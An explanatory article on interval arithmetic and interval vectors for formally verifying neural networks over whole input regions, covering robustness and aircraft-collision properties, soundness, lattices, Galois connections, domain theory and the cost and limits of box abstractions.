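# Interval vectors: verifying neural networks over whole regions of input

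## What it means to verify a network over a region of inputs

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. Running the network checks one input at a time, but a safety claim usually covers a range of inputs, such as every speed between two limits or every slightly altered version of a photograph, and a range of real numbers contains infinitely many points. Interval methods calculate with whole ranges, storing each one as its two endpoints. They store a region with several coordinates as a box with one range per coordinate, called an interval vector. From that box they compute bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the region. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one ordinary run. The bounds are often wider than necessary, and much of the research in the area is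 about tightening them.

### The network as a function

In a proof, a network is treated as a function f that takes n real numbers and returns m real numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) builds such functions mainly from two kinds of operation. An affine operation multiplies its inputs by constants and adds a constant. A layer of affine operations has the form Wx + b, where W is the matrix of weights and b is the vector of biases. An activation function is then applied to each resulting number separately. A very common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. Another is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps every number to one between 0 and 1. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through the layers in one direction.

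The function f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) is a very small network of this kind, with one affine operation and one ReLU. It returns 3 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1. Larger networks repeat the same two steps with many numbers per layer. A classifier has one output per class, and the label is the class with the largest output. A controller's outputs may be scores for the available actions. Verification starts after training, so the weights are fixed, and the methods here assume that whoever does the proof can read all of them.

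### Precondition and postcondition

Nobody can write down a formula for what counts as a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly. But people can write down narrower properties that a good network should have. Albarghouthi states each property in a form close to Hoare logic, an older notation for proofs about programs. A precondition defines a set of inputs, and a postcondition states what the network's outputs must satisfy. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition.

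The most studied property is robustness. Take a greyscale image c of a handwritten digit, with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The precondition covers every image x whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixel of c by at most 0.1. The postcondition requires that f give x the same label it gives c. Each pixel can change independently, so the set contains speckled versions of the digit as well as uniformly brighter and darker ones.

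The second example is a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Its inputs are the speeds of the two aircraft, the distance between them, two angles and the previous action. Its outputs are scores for turning left or right, turning hard left or right, and doing nothing. The system takes the action with the lowest score. One property covers the case where the other aircraft, called the intruder, is far away and slow. If the distance is at least 55,947 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, then the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. An interval method also needs a finite upper limit on the distance and finite limits on the remaining inputs.

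*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of property local, because it concerns the neighbourhood of one sample input, and the second kind global. Global properties give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to state for images and text, where a single pixel or feature has no clear meaning on its own.

A network can satisfy either property and still be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. In the aircraft example, a score below 1,500 for doing nothing does not guarantee that the system will choose that action, because it chooses the action with the lowest score and another may score lower. Albarghouthi agrees with researchers who think that finding the right property is harder than proving that a network satisfies it.

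### Why testing points cannot settle the question

Developers normally check a property by running the network on a finite sample of the inputs the property covers. With the previous action fixed, the aircraft network has five numerical inputs, so a grid of 100 values per input needs 100^5 = 10^10 runs. That is a lot of computation, but it is feasible for a small network. For the image of the digit, even two values per pixel give 2^784, or about 10^236, combinations, which is too many for any computer to run.

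The gaps between the grid points are a worse problem than the cost. Suppose that all five inputs run from 0 to 1, and consider the function

g(x) = 500·relu(x − 0.503) − 1000·relu(x − 0.505) + 500·relu(x − 0.507).

It equals 0 everywhere except between 0.503 and 0.507, where it climbs to 1 and comes down again. Now build the network

f(x₁, …, x₅) = relu(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + g(x₃) + g(x₄) + g(x₅) − 4).

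The network has 16 ReLUs, and it returns 1 when all five inputs equal 0.505. On the grid 0.01, 0.02, …, 1.00, every g is 0, so all 10^10 runs return 0. A tester using this grid to check that the output stays below 0.5 would record ten billion passes, even though the property is false. Random sampling would probably miss the failure too, because the region where the output differs from 0 fills less than one part in 10^14 of the input space. Ten billion random draws would have less than one chance in ten thousand of landing in it. The example is contrived, but trained networks are also known to fail on inputs very close to ones they handle correctly.

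A fine enough grid of test points can prove a property of the whole region if there is a proven limit on how steep the function is, because the output then cannot change much between neighbouring points. But such a limit is itself a claim about every point in the region, so testing points cannot establish it. Testing every possible input is also impractical, even though a computer holds only finitely many numbers. The common 32-bit format has about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, which makes about 10^45 combinations for five inputs.

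Testing can disprove the property but not prove it, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once.

### The exact image and a larger set

For a set X of inputs, the exact image f(X) is the set of outputs that the network really produces on X:

f(X) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }.

Let X be the set of inputs that the precondition admits, and let ψ be the set of outputs that the postcondition allows. The property holds exactly when f(X) ⊆ ψ, meaning that every output in the exact image f(X) is allowed. One comparison between two sets therefore replaces an infinite number of separate checks.

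For the one-line network above, the exact image is easy to find by hand. As x runs over [−1, 1], the affine part 2x + 1 runs from −1 to 3, and the ReLU cuts the negative part to 0, so f(X) = [0, 3]. Larger networks are rarely this easy. We can't check every input, because there are infinitely many. In principle, a ReLU network can be described by finitely many cases, because each ReLU either passes its input on or cuts it to 0, and the whole network is affine once we fix which of the two happens at every ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs, however, has up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Many of them never occur on a given X, and good algorithms skip many more, but Singh and colleagues report that checking robustness for feed-forward ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method avoids explosive growth in running time on the worst cases.

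The way out is to stop asking for f(X) and to compute a larger set that is easy to handle. One first chooses a family of sets that a machine can store in a few numbers. A box around the digit image needs 784 lower limits and 784 upper limits, so 1,568 numbers describe an infinite set of images. One then replaces each operation of the network by a version that takes a stored set and returns a stored set containing every possible result. Because no step drops a possible value, the set Y at the end of the chain contains the whole exact image. If Y fits inside ψ, then so does f(X), since

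f(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ ψ.

That is a proof for every point in X, including all the points that no one has ever run.

### Soundness, completeness and failed proofs

A verification method is sound if its computed set includes every output that can occur, so a result of "proved" can be trusted. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it is meant to check. Neither property alone is enough to make a method useful. A method that always returns the entire number line as its output set is sound but proves nothing of interest. A method that returns "proved" for every property is complete, since it misses no true property, but its results carry no information.

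A method that computes a set larger than the exact image can fail to prove a true property. In the earlier example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) has exact image [0, 3] on X = [−1, 1]. Suppose a sound but loose method returns Y = [0, 4]. This proves that the output is at most 5. It does not prove that the output is at most 3.5, which is true, because Y contains values above 3.5. It also does not prove that the output is at most 2, which is false. Y alone is not enough to distinguish these two failures. No input in X produces an output above 3, so any apparent violation between 3 and 4 is spurious. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that a counterexample exists, unless the computed set lies entirely outside the allowed outputs, in which case every input in X violates the property.

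This is why the verifiers that Singh and colleagues describe can return "unknown", as well as "proved" or "disproved", when they can neither complete the proof nor produce an actual counterexample. This is reasonable for safety work, because an "unknown" means further effort with a more precise method or a smaller region, whereas a false "proved" could lead people to deploy a dangerous system. Complete methods for ReLU networks exist, and typically pass the network and the property to a constraint solver, but they take longer to run. Albarghouthi estimated in 2021 that they could handle around a hundred thousand ReLUs, which was small compared with the leading networks of the time.

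An early experiment already had most of these features. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, a paper from the 1994 NIPS machine-learning conference, Thrun trained a network on 8,192 examples to compute the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table, so Thrun looked for rules of the form "if the angles lie in this box, the position is safe". To prove a rule, he assumed that some input in the box gave an unsafe output. He then attached an interval to every unit of the network and narrowed the intervals step by step with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. If the intervals became inconsistent, no such input could exist, and the rule held for the entire box.

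One rule had just two conditions, an upper limit of 90.5° on the second joint and of 27.3° on the third, and it covered 17.1% of all configurations by volume. On average, 11 rules covered more than half of the space, but 10,000 rules still covered only 84.4%, because the boxes had to become smaller and smaller near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Thrun also noted that his method handled the layers one at a time, which made it overly conservative and could leave a correct rule unproved. Such a method is now called sound but incomplete. His proofs applied to the network rather than the arm, so a proven rule would carry over any error in the network's prediction of the tip's position.

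### Origins

Scattered rules for calculating with intervals had appeared in print by 1931, and Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) made them into a general method for bounding errors in computation. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a theory of how to analyse a program by running it on descriptions of sets of values instead of the values themselves. Kwon, Ishibuchi and Tanaka (1994), in *Neural Networks with Interval Weights for Nonlinear Mappings of Interval Vectors*, used interval arithmetic to pass interval vectors through networks, although they wanted to approximate functions of interval data, not to prove anything about safety. In the same year Thrun proved statements about whole boxes using linear programming, which goes beyond plain interval arithmetic but gives the same limits for a layer when only a box constrains its inputs. Pulina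 and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, brought the problem to the program-verification community. They replaced the network with an abstract version whose safety implies the safety of the original, and refined that version whenever a counterexample turned out to be spurious. Albarghouthi dates the first use of interval arithmetic in neural network verification to a group of papers from 2018, though that date better fits the start of a sustained line of work than the invention of the idea. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, list 2018 applications to image classifiers and control systems, and a 2019 application to language.

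## The sub-intervals of a bounded range

The simplest case is a network with one input, such as the brightness of a single pixel. Suppose that this input can only take values between two finite limits a and b, with a < b. The closed range D = [a, b] is then the input's bounded domain, and a region of inputs is a subset of D. Interval methods store only subsets of one shape, the closed sub-intervals of D. Together they form the set

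I(D) = { [l, u] : a ≤ l ≤ u ≤ b }.

The interval [l, u] contains every number from l to u, including l and u. A single value x is the sub-interval [x, x], and the largest sub-interval is D. A network with several inputs needs an interval vector, which has one interval per input. Most of the examples below use D = [0, 1], the range of a pixel's brightness.

The definition requires finite limits and closed intervals, and both requirements are reasonable for neural networks. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) point out that a network's input space is in practice a bounded region. Wang and colleagues leave out unbounded boxes for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues also justify the use of closed sets. If a sensor measures an input with an error smaller than some δ > 0, and the true value lies strictly between 0.2 and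 0.6, the reading can be anything strictly between 0.2 − δ and 0.6 + δ. The possible readings are exactly the same if the true value may also equal 0.2 or 0.6. However small δ is, the readings cannot show whether the range contains its endpoints, so including them makes no practical difference.

### Intervals as points in a triangle

Two numbers determine an interval, so each member of I(D) corresponds to a point in a plane with l on the horizontal axis and u on the vertical axis. The points that satisfy a ≤ l ≤ u ≤ b form a triangle with corners at (a, a), (b, b) and (a, b). The single values lie on its long side, the diagonal u = l, and the top-left corner, (a, b), is D itself. The height of a point above the diagonal is u − l, the width of the interval. On D = [0, 1], the interval [0.2, 0.6] is the point (0.2, 0.6), which lies 0.4 above the diagonal.

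The picture also shows which intervals contain which. Any other interval that contains [0.2, 0.6] starts no later and ends no earlier, so its point lies above (0.2, 0.6), to the left of it, or both. The intervals inside [0.2, 0.6] fill a smaller triangle of the same shape, with its right-angled corner at (0.2, 0.6) and its long side on the diagonal.

The same interval can also be written with its centre c and radius r:

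c = (l + u)/2, r = (u − l)/2, so that l = c − r and u = c + r.

In this form [0.2, 0.6] is 0.4 ± 0.2. For the interval to stay inside D, its radius must lie between 0 and the distance from c to the nearer end of D. An interval with centre c and radius r lies inside one with centre c′ and radius r′ exactly when |c − c′| ≤ r′ − r, which means the outer interval's radius must exceed the inner one's by at least the distance between their centres.

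Robustness properties usually start from a centre and a radius, because they allow a value to move by at most a fixed amount. Near the edge of D, restricting the interval to D can change its centre and radius. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.1 gives [0.85, 1.05], but no pixel is brighter than 1, so the region to verify is [0.85, 1]. This interval has centre 0.925 and radius 0.075, so the original brightness is no longer at its centre.

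### Inclusion, intersection and hull

Inclusion orders the intervals. For two members of I(D),

[l, u] ⊆ [l′, u′] exactly when l′ ≤ l and u ≤ u′.

Two comparisons of numbers therefore answer a question about infinitely many points. For a network with one output and an allowed interval of outputs, the last step of an interval proof requires only these two comparisons. The order is partial because some pairs of intervals, such as [0.1, 0.4] and [0.3, 0.7], are not comparable, since neither contains the other.

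The intersection of two overlapping intervals runs from the larger lower endpoint to the smaller upper endpoint. For these two it is [0.3, 0.4]. The hull of their union runs from the smaller lower endpoint to the larger upper endpoint, which gives [0.1, 0.7]. Here the hull equals the union because the intervals overlap. The intervals [0.1, 0.2] and [0.6, 0.9] do not overlap, so the hull of their union, [0.1, 0.9], also contains the numbers between 0.2 and 0.6, which belong to neither interval.

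The second pair shares no numbers, so its intersection is the empty set ∅. The empty set has no endpoints and does not belong to I(D), so it must be added as an extra element contained in every interval. Any two elements then have a meet, the largest element contained in both, and a join, the smallest element containing both. An ordered set with this property is a lattice. Here the meet is the intersection and the join is the hull of the union.

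The order in which an analysis takes hulls and intersections can change the result. In a program-analysis example from Miné's *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants* (2017), the task is to check whether either of the values 0 and 2 equals 1. Forming the hull first gives [0, 2], and intersecting this with [1, 1] leaves [1, 1]. Intersecting each value with [1, 1] first gives ∅ both times, and the hull of the two results is ∅, so only this order rules out the value 1. Postponing the hull never gives a worse answer, but it means keeping more separate pieces, which takes more work.

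### Why finite limits matter

In a lattice, any two elements have a join, and so does any finite number of them, but an infinite set may not. Regions of inputs are usually infinite sets, which may have no minimum or maximum. For example, the numbers 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on get closer to 1 but never reach it, so the set has no maximum. It does have a supremum, or least upper bound, which is 1. Similarly, the infimum is the greatest lower bound.

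In a bounded domain, every non-empty set X of values has both. The number a is a lower bound for X and b is an upper bound, and a basic property of the real numbers is that a non-empty set with an upper bound has a least one, and likewise for lower bounds. Hence

a ≤ inf X ≤ sup X ≤ b.

It follows that any family of non-empty intervals [lᵢ, uᵢ] in D, finite or infinite, has the hull [inf lᵢ, sup uᵢ], which is also an interval in D. The family's intersection is [sup lᵢ, inf uᵢ] if sup lᵢ ≤ inf uᵢ, and ∅ otherwise. The hull is the family's join and the intersection is its meet, so I(D) together with ∅ is a complete lattice, meaning an ordered set in which every family has a join and a meet. Its top is D and its bottom is ∅.

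Without limits on the range, some families of intervals have no interval that contains them all. Miné gives the example of the integer intervals [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. No integer n can be the upper endpoint of an interval containing all of them, because the family includes [0, n + 1]. The usual fix is to allow −∞ and +∞ as endpoints. This larger collection contains the bounded intervals, the half-lines [−∞, u] and [l, +∞], the whole line and the empty set. Ranzato and Zanella (2019) use it in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, which applies interval methods to an older type of classifier.

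Program analysers need infinite endpoints because a loop can increase a variable without any known limit. A feed-forward network has no loops. The numbers inside it can leave D, as 2x + 1 does when x = 1 and D = [0, 1], but each is a continuous function of inputs from closed bounded intervals, so it has a smallest and a largest value. Zhou and colleagues use this to show that a network with inputs between −M and M has its output in some interval [−M′, M′]. Finite endpoints also avoid expressions such as 0 × ∞, which would arise whenever a zero weight multiplied an infinite endpoint and would need a special rule.

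### From sets to intervals and back

Two maps connect arbitrary sets of values with intervals. The abstraction α takes a set X ⊆ D to its hull:

α(X) = [inf X, sup X] if X is not empty, and α(∅) = ∅.

The concretisation γ goes the other way and takes an interval to the set of points it stands for:

γ([l, u]) = { x ∈ D : l ≤ x ≤ u }, and γ(∅) = ∅.

The difference between [l, u] and γ([l, u]) matters for computation because a computer stores [l, u] as two numbers, whereas γ([l, u]) is usually an infinite set. An interval analysis works only on the pairs of numbers, and γ defines the set of values that the resulting pair represents. Most authors drop γ when there is no risk of confusion.

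The two maps satisfy a rule called a Galois connection. For every set X ⊆ D and every J that is an interval in D or ∅,

α(X) ⊆ J exactly when X ⊆ γ(J).

If X is non-empty and J = [l, u], then X ⊆ γ(J) exactly when l is a lower bound of X and u is an upper bound. Since inf X is the greatest lower bound and sup X the least upper bound, this is equivalent to l ≤ inf X and sup X ≤ u, which means α(X) ⊆ J. If X is empty, both inclusions hold, and if J is empty but X is not, neither holds.

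The rule shows that α(X) is the best interval for X. Setting J = α(X) makes the left side true, so the right side is also true, and the hull contains all of X, as soundness requires. For any other interval J that contains X, the right side is true, so α(X) ⊆ J. Therefore, no interval smaller than the hull contains X.

Let f be a network with one output, and suppose that the property to verify requires the output to lie in an interval J. The outputs have their own bounded domain, and by the Galois connection for that domain, the exact image f(X) is contained in γ(J) exactly when its hull α(f(X)) is contained in J. Replacing the exact image by its hull therefore cannot make a true property of this kind unprovable, and an interval method that fails to prove one must have computed something wider than the hull. For the earlier one-line network with exact image [0, 3], the numbers 0 and 3 are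 enough to answer every question about upper and lower limits on the output. The hull may not be enough to prove a property such as "the output is never between 1 and 2", because the allowed outputs have a gap.

The definitions imply that converting an interval to its set of points and back returns the same interval, so α(γ(J)) = J. Repeating the round trip on a set therefore loses no information beyond what was lost when the set first became an interval. The hull of a union is also the hull of the separate hulls, so an analyst can split a set into parts, abstract each part and join the results to get the same interval as abstracting the whole set at once.

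Not every family of sets has a best member for each X. Miné gives the example of a disc and the polygons that enclose it. There is no smallest such polygon, because one can always cut a little more off a corner without touching the disc. A family can also fail because it has too few sets. Suppose an analysis can only record "at least 0", "at most 0", "anything" or "nothing". The value 0 then fits both "at least 0" and "at most 0", and neither is better than the other, because the family lacks their intersection, {0}. Closed intervals avoid this problem because the intersection of any collection of them is again a closed interval or empty. Ranzato and Zanella note that convex polyhedra and zonotopes, two richer families that verifiers use, have no such abstraction map. Methods that use them can still be sound, but their designers have to choose which enclosing set to use.

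### What the hull loses

Even the best interval can describe a set poorly. The hull of {0.1, 0.9} is [0.1, 0.9], which keeps the set's smallest and largest values but also includes every number between them. An analysis that starts from the hull has to consider an input of 0.5, and if the network behaves badly there, the proof fails even though that input never occurs.

The open interval from 0.2 to 0.6 has infimum 0.2 and supremum 0.6. Its hull is [0.2, 0.6], which adds only the two endpoints. The limits are then no longer strict, so "less than 0.6" becomes "at most 0.6". This rarely matters. If f is continuous, its value at an endpoint is a limit of its values at points inside, so adding the endpoints doesn't change the infimum or supremum of the outputs.

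The third test is a set with a gap, [0, 0.3] ∪ [0.7, 1], which might describe a pixel that is either dark or bright. Its infimum is 0 and its supremum is 1, so its hull is the whole of D. The hull includes the 40% of the range that the set excludes, so using it leaves the analysis with no information about the pixel. Verifying [0, 0.3] and [0.7, 1] separately avoids this problem but requires two runs instead of one.

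In return, intervals are very economical. An ordinary greyscale image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. There are 256 ways to choose an interval with a single value, 255 ways to choose one with two neighbouring values, and so on down to one way to choose all 256. The total is

256 × 257 / 2 = 32,896

non-empty intervals. The number of non-empty subsets is 2^256 − 1, or about 10^77. Two 8-bit endpoints take 16 bits to store, while an arbitrary subset takes 256 bits, one for each value that may or may not belong to it. With real numbers the difference is greater still, because an arbitrary set of real numbers may have no finite description at all.

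The same count gives an idea of how much information the hull can discard. Any subset that contains both 0 and 255 has the full range as its hull. There are 2^254 such subsets, about a quarter of the total, and the abstraction maps them all to the same interval. Intervals would be a bad way to store subsets picked at random, but the sets in a verification problem are rarely like that. A tolerance around a pixel's value is already an interval, so its abstraction is exact.

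### Intervals as partial information

Domain theory, a branch of mathematics that models computation as the gradual gaining of information, orders the same intervals by how informative they are. *Mathematics of Domains* (2015) treats [l, u] as a partially defined number, known only to be at least l and at most u. A smaller interval then carries more information. Domain theorists write x ⊑ y when y is at least as informative as x, which for intervals means y ⊆ x. *Temporal Type Theory* (2017) warns newcomers that this reversed inclusion may look the wrong way round. It turns the triangle upside down, with D at the bottom and the single values at the top. The whole range D is the least informative element because the number was already known to lie in it. The empty set is usually left out because it contains no number.

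If one calculation shows that a number lies in [0.1, 0.4] and another shows that it lies in [0.3, 0.7], then the number lies in their intersection, [0.3, 0.4]. If the two intervals do not overlap, at least one of the calculations is wrong.

A sequence of improving estimates is a sequence of nested intervals. Suppose that the aim is to find the number between 0 and 1 whose square is 0.5. Testing the midpoint each time and keeping the half that contains the answer gives

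[0, 1] ⊇ [0.5, 1] ⊇ [0.5, 0.75] ⊇ [0.625, 0.75] ⊇ [0.6875, 0.75] ⊇ …

Each interval is half as wide as the one before. The lower endpoints never decrease and the upper endpoints never increase, so the intersection of all the intervals is [sup lₙ, inf uₙ]. Because the widths shrink to 0, these two endpoints are equal, and the sequence converges to the point 0.7071….

The argument requires the intervals to be both closed and bounded. The nested open intervals (0, 1/n) have no point in common, and neither do the nested half-lines [n, +∞). Closed and bounded subsets of the real line are called compact, and nested non-empty compact sets always have at least one common point. Zhou and colleagues work with compact sets throughout. In their framework the limit of a nested sequence is its intersection, so a nested sequence of sound estimates always has a non-empty limit.

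Domain theory also has a stricter way of comparing intervals, the way-below relation. An interval x is way below an interval y if every nested sequence that shrinks to y, or to something inside y, lies within x after finitely many steps. On the unrestricted real line, this holds exactly when y lies in the interior of x, which is x without its endpoints. Zhou's group gives the example of [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The interval [0, 2] contains [0, 1] but is not way below it, because the intervals [−2^(−n), 1 + 2^(−n)] shrink to [0, 1], yet each contains negative numbers and so does not fit inside [0, 2].

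The rule is different at the edges of a bounded range. If D = [0, 3], no interval can extend below 0, so the sequence in that example isn't available and [0, 2] is way below [0, 1] after all. *Mathematics of Domains* gives the exact rule, which requires the larger interval to extend beyond the smaller one at each end, except at an end where both reach the limit of D. The full range D is way below every interval, including itself.

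In practice, this relation means that a property that holds with some room to spare is easier to prove than one that only just holds. Suppose a verifier produces ever tighter output bounds that shrink to the hull of the exact image. If the allowed interval is way below that hull, the verifier will complete the proof after finitely many steps. Otherwise it may never finish, even if the property is true. For example, if a network's exact image is [0, 3] and the verifier's nth bound is [0, 3 + 1/n], the second bound proves that the output is at most 3.5. No bound proves that the output is at most 3, because every one extends past 3.

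Domain theory also explains why a computer can work with real numbers that it cannot write down. A basis is a collection of simple elements such that every element is the limit of the basis elements way below it. Zhou and colleagues use the intervals whose endpoints are rational, that is, fractions of whole numbers. The square root of 0.5 is not rational, but [0.7, 0.8], [0.70, 0.71] and [0.707, 0.708] have rational endpoints and are successively narrower intervals that contain it. *Constructive Domains with Classical Witnesses* (2019) gives the test for two rational intervals: [p, q] is way below [p′, q′] exactly when p < p′ ≤ q′ < q. That paper does not confine its intervals to a bounded range, so the exception at the edges of D does not arise.

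The rational intervals that contain a real number determine it completely, and *Unified Approach to Real Numbers in Various Mathematical Settings* (2014) bases one of its constructions of the real numbers on this fact. There are only countably many rational intervals, so a program could in principle list them one by one, which is impossible for the real numbers. Other endpoints work just as well if they are dense, meaning that some of them lie between any two different numbers in D. Fractions whose denominators are powers of 2 are dense and suit binary computers. A computer that stores numbers at a fixed length can represent only finitely many endpoints, so it has to round lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up to keep its intervals sound.

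## Interval vectors for networks with several inputs

A network with n inputs needs one interval for each of them. Let the bounded domain of input i be Dᵢ = [aᵢ, bᵢ]. The domains can differ, since one input may be a speed in feet per second and another an angle in radians. An interval vector takes one sub-interval from each domain:

B = ([l₁, u₁], …, [lₙ, uₙ]), with aᵢ ≤ lᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i.

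The set of all these vectors is the product I(D₁) × … × I(Dₙ). Each vector stands for the points whose coordinates all lie in their intervals:

γ(B) = { (x₁, …, xₙ) : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i }.

With two inputs, this set is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and with three it is an ordinary box. The word "box" applies to any number of inputs, although Albarghouthi also uses "hyperrectangle". An interval of width 0 makes the box flat in that direction, so ([0.2, 0.6], [0.5, 0.5]) is a line segment. If every interval has width 0, the box is a single point, which is the kind of input a network normally receives.

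### Comparing and combining boxes

Inclusion, intersection and hull all work one coordinate at a time. A box B lies inside a box B′ exactly when each interval of B lies inside the corresponding interval of B′, so checking inclusion takes 2n comparisons. The intersection of two overlapping boxes consists of the intersections of their corresponding intervals, and their hull consists of the hulls of those intervals.

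If D₁ = D₂ = [0, 2], the boxes ([0, 2], [0, 1]) and ([0, 1], [0, 2]) have intersection ([0, 1], [0, 1]) and hull ([0, 2], [0, 2]). Their union is an L-shape of area 3, but their hull has area 4. The union of two overlapping intervals always equals their hull, but this isn't always true of boxes with two or more coordinates. The union of two boxes is a box only if one contains the other, or if they agree in every coordinate but one and overlap or touch in that one.

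To find the smallest box around an arbitrary set X, one projects X onto each axis and takes the hull of each projection. The projection onto axis i is the set of values that the ith coordinate takes in X:

projᵢ(X) = { xᵢ : x ∈ X }, and α(X) = (α(proj₁(X)), …, α(projₙ(X))) for non-empty X.

For the three points (0.1, 0.8), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.2), the projections are {0.1, 0.3, 0.4} and {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}, so the box is ([0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]). *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) defines PyRAT's simplest abstraction this way.

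The Galois connection for single intervals also holds for boxes. A non-empty set X lies inside γ(B) exactly when every projection projᵢ(X) lies inside [lᵢ, uᵢ]. By the rule for one coordinate, this holds exactly when the hull of each projection lies inside [lᵢ, uᵢ], which means α(X) ⊆ B. So α(X) is the smallest box containing X.

### Why there is only one empty box

The boxes ([0, 0.4], [0, 0.3]) and ([0.2, 1], [0.5, 1]) overlap in their first coordinate but not in their second. Intersecting them coordinate by coordinate gives ([0.2, 0.4], ∅). No point has a second coordinate in the empty set, so this vector represents the empty set, whatever its first interval is. The vectors (∅, [0, 1]) and (∅, ∅) also represent the empty set.

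Keeping all these vectors as separate objects would cause two problems. First, the coordinatewise order would treat ([0.2, 0.4], ∅) and ([0.6, 0.8], ∅) as incomparable, although both represent the empty set. Second, hulls would be too wide. The hull of the empty set and the box ([0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.5]) should be that box, but if the empty set is stored as ([0, 1], ∅), the coordinatewise hull is ([0, 1], [0.4, 0.5]), whose first interval is ten times as wide as it should be.

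The remedy is to merge every vector that has an empty component into a single element ∅. Miné (2024), in *Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, calls this element a "smashed" bottom element. Two 8-bit inputs have 32,896 non-empty intervals each, so merging replaces 65,793 descriptions of the empty set with one. The boxes and ∅ then form a complete lattice, as the intervals of a single bounded domain do. The top of the lattice is the box (D₁, …, Dₙ).

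An empty box is also a useful warning that the precondition may be wrong. Suppose a network expects an angle in radians between −π and π, and someone writes the precondition 40 ≤ θ ≤ 60 with degrees in mind. The intersection of the precondition with the bounded domain is empty, so no input meets the precondition. Every property then holds for every network, and the proof is worthless.

### The cost of storing a box

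A box around the digit image has two flat faces for each of the 784 pixels, and one number gives the position of each face. At four bytes per number, the 1,568 numbers take up about 6 kilobytes.

The same box has far more corners than faces. Each corner combines the lower or upper limit of every pixel, so there are 2^784 corners. That is too many to list, but interval methods don't have to list them. Checking whether one box of images lies inside another takes 1,568 comparisons. If the image doubles in width and height, the number of limits quadruples to 6,272, while the number of corners is raised to the fourth power.

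The box is this small because it bounds each coordinate separately. The 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs, so storing even one number for each pair would take almost 200 times as much space as the box.

### Lost relations between inputs

Albarghouthi illustrates the loss with the diagonal {(x, x) : 0 ≤ x ≤ 1}. Both of its projections are [0, 1], so its box is the full unit square. The diagonal has no area, and the square contains points such as (1, 0), whose coordinates differ as much as possible. The other diagonal, where x + y = 1, has the same box. An analysis that starts from the square therefore cannot distinguish inputs that were always equal from inputs that moved in opposite directions.

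Round sets fit better at first. A disc of radius r has area πr² and its box has area 4r², so the disc fills π/4 of the box, or about 79%. The fit becomes worse with every added coordinate. A ball fills 52% of its box in three dimensions and 16% in five. For an even number n of dimensions the fraction is

π^(n/2) / (2^n · (n/2)!),

which for n = 10 is π^5 / (1024 · 120), or about 0.25%. For n = 784 it is about 10^(−889). The rest of the volume lies towards the corners. A corner is r√n away from the centre, and since √784 = 28, the corners of the image-sized box are 28 times as far out as the surface of the ball.

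A family of sets is non-relational if it keeps no information about how the coordinates depend on one another. Miné makes this exact with Cartesian abstraction, an operation that takes a set X to the set of all points whose coordinates each occur in some point of X, though not necessarily the same point. In his example, X contains the pairs of numbers from {0, 2} whose sum is at most 2, which are (0, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 0). Both coordinates can be 0 or 2, so Cartesian abstraction adds (2, 2). In a non-relational family, any two sets with the same Cartesian abstraction have the same representation.

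Boxes are non-relational, and they also lose information by filling the gaps in each projection. For the three pairs in Miné's example, forgetting the relation adds one point, and taking hulls then adds the rest of the square ([0, 2], [0, 2]). The diagonal's projections have no gaps, so the whole loss comes from forgetting the relation. Nothing is lost for a set that is already a product of intervals.

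Relational families also store relations between coordinates. A zonotope, for example, describes each coordinate as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range over [−1, 1]. The diagonal is the zonotope (0.5 + 0.5ε, 0.5 + 0.5ε), in which both coordinates use the same ε and therefore stay equal. But zonotopes have no abstraction map for arbitrary sets, so Lemesle and colleagues describe a fallback: compute a box and convert it to a zonotope. The conversion gives each coordinate its own variable, so it can't recover a relation that the box has lost.

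Relations also arise between the numbers inside a network, even when the inputs are independent, and intervals lose those too.

### Turning preconditions into boxes

A proof over a box covers the precondition only if the box contains every input that the precondition admits. Some preconditions are boxes already. The robustness property for images allows every pixel to differ from the original image c by at most ε. Verifiers write this with the l∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value among the coordinates of a vector, and call the set of allowed images the l∞ ball around c:

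{ x : |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every i } = [c₁ − ε, c₁ + ε] × … × [cₙ − ε, cₙ + ε].

This "ball" is a box, so an interval vector represents it exactly, even after intersection with the bounded domains. Each pixel can also have its own tolerance without extra computation.

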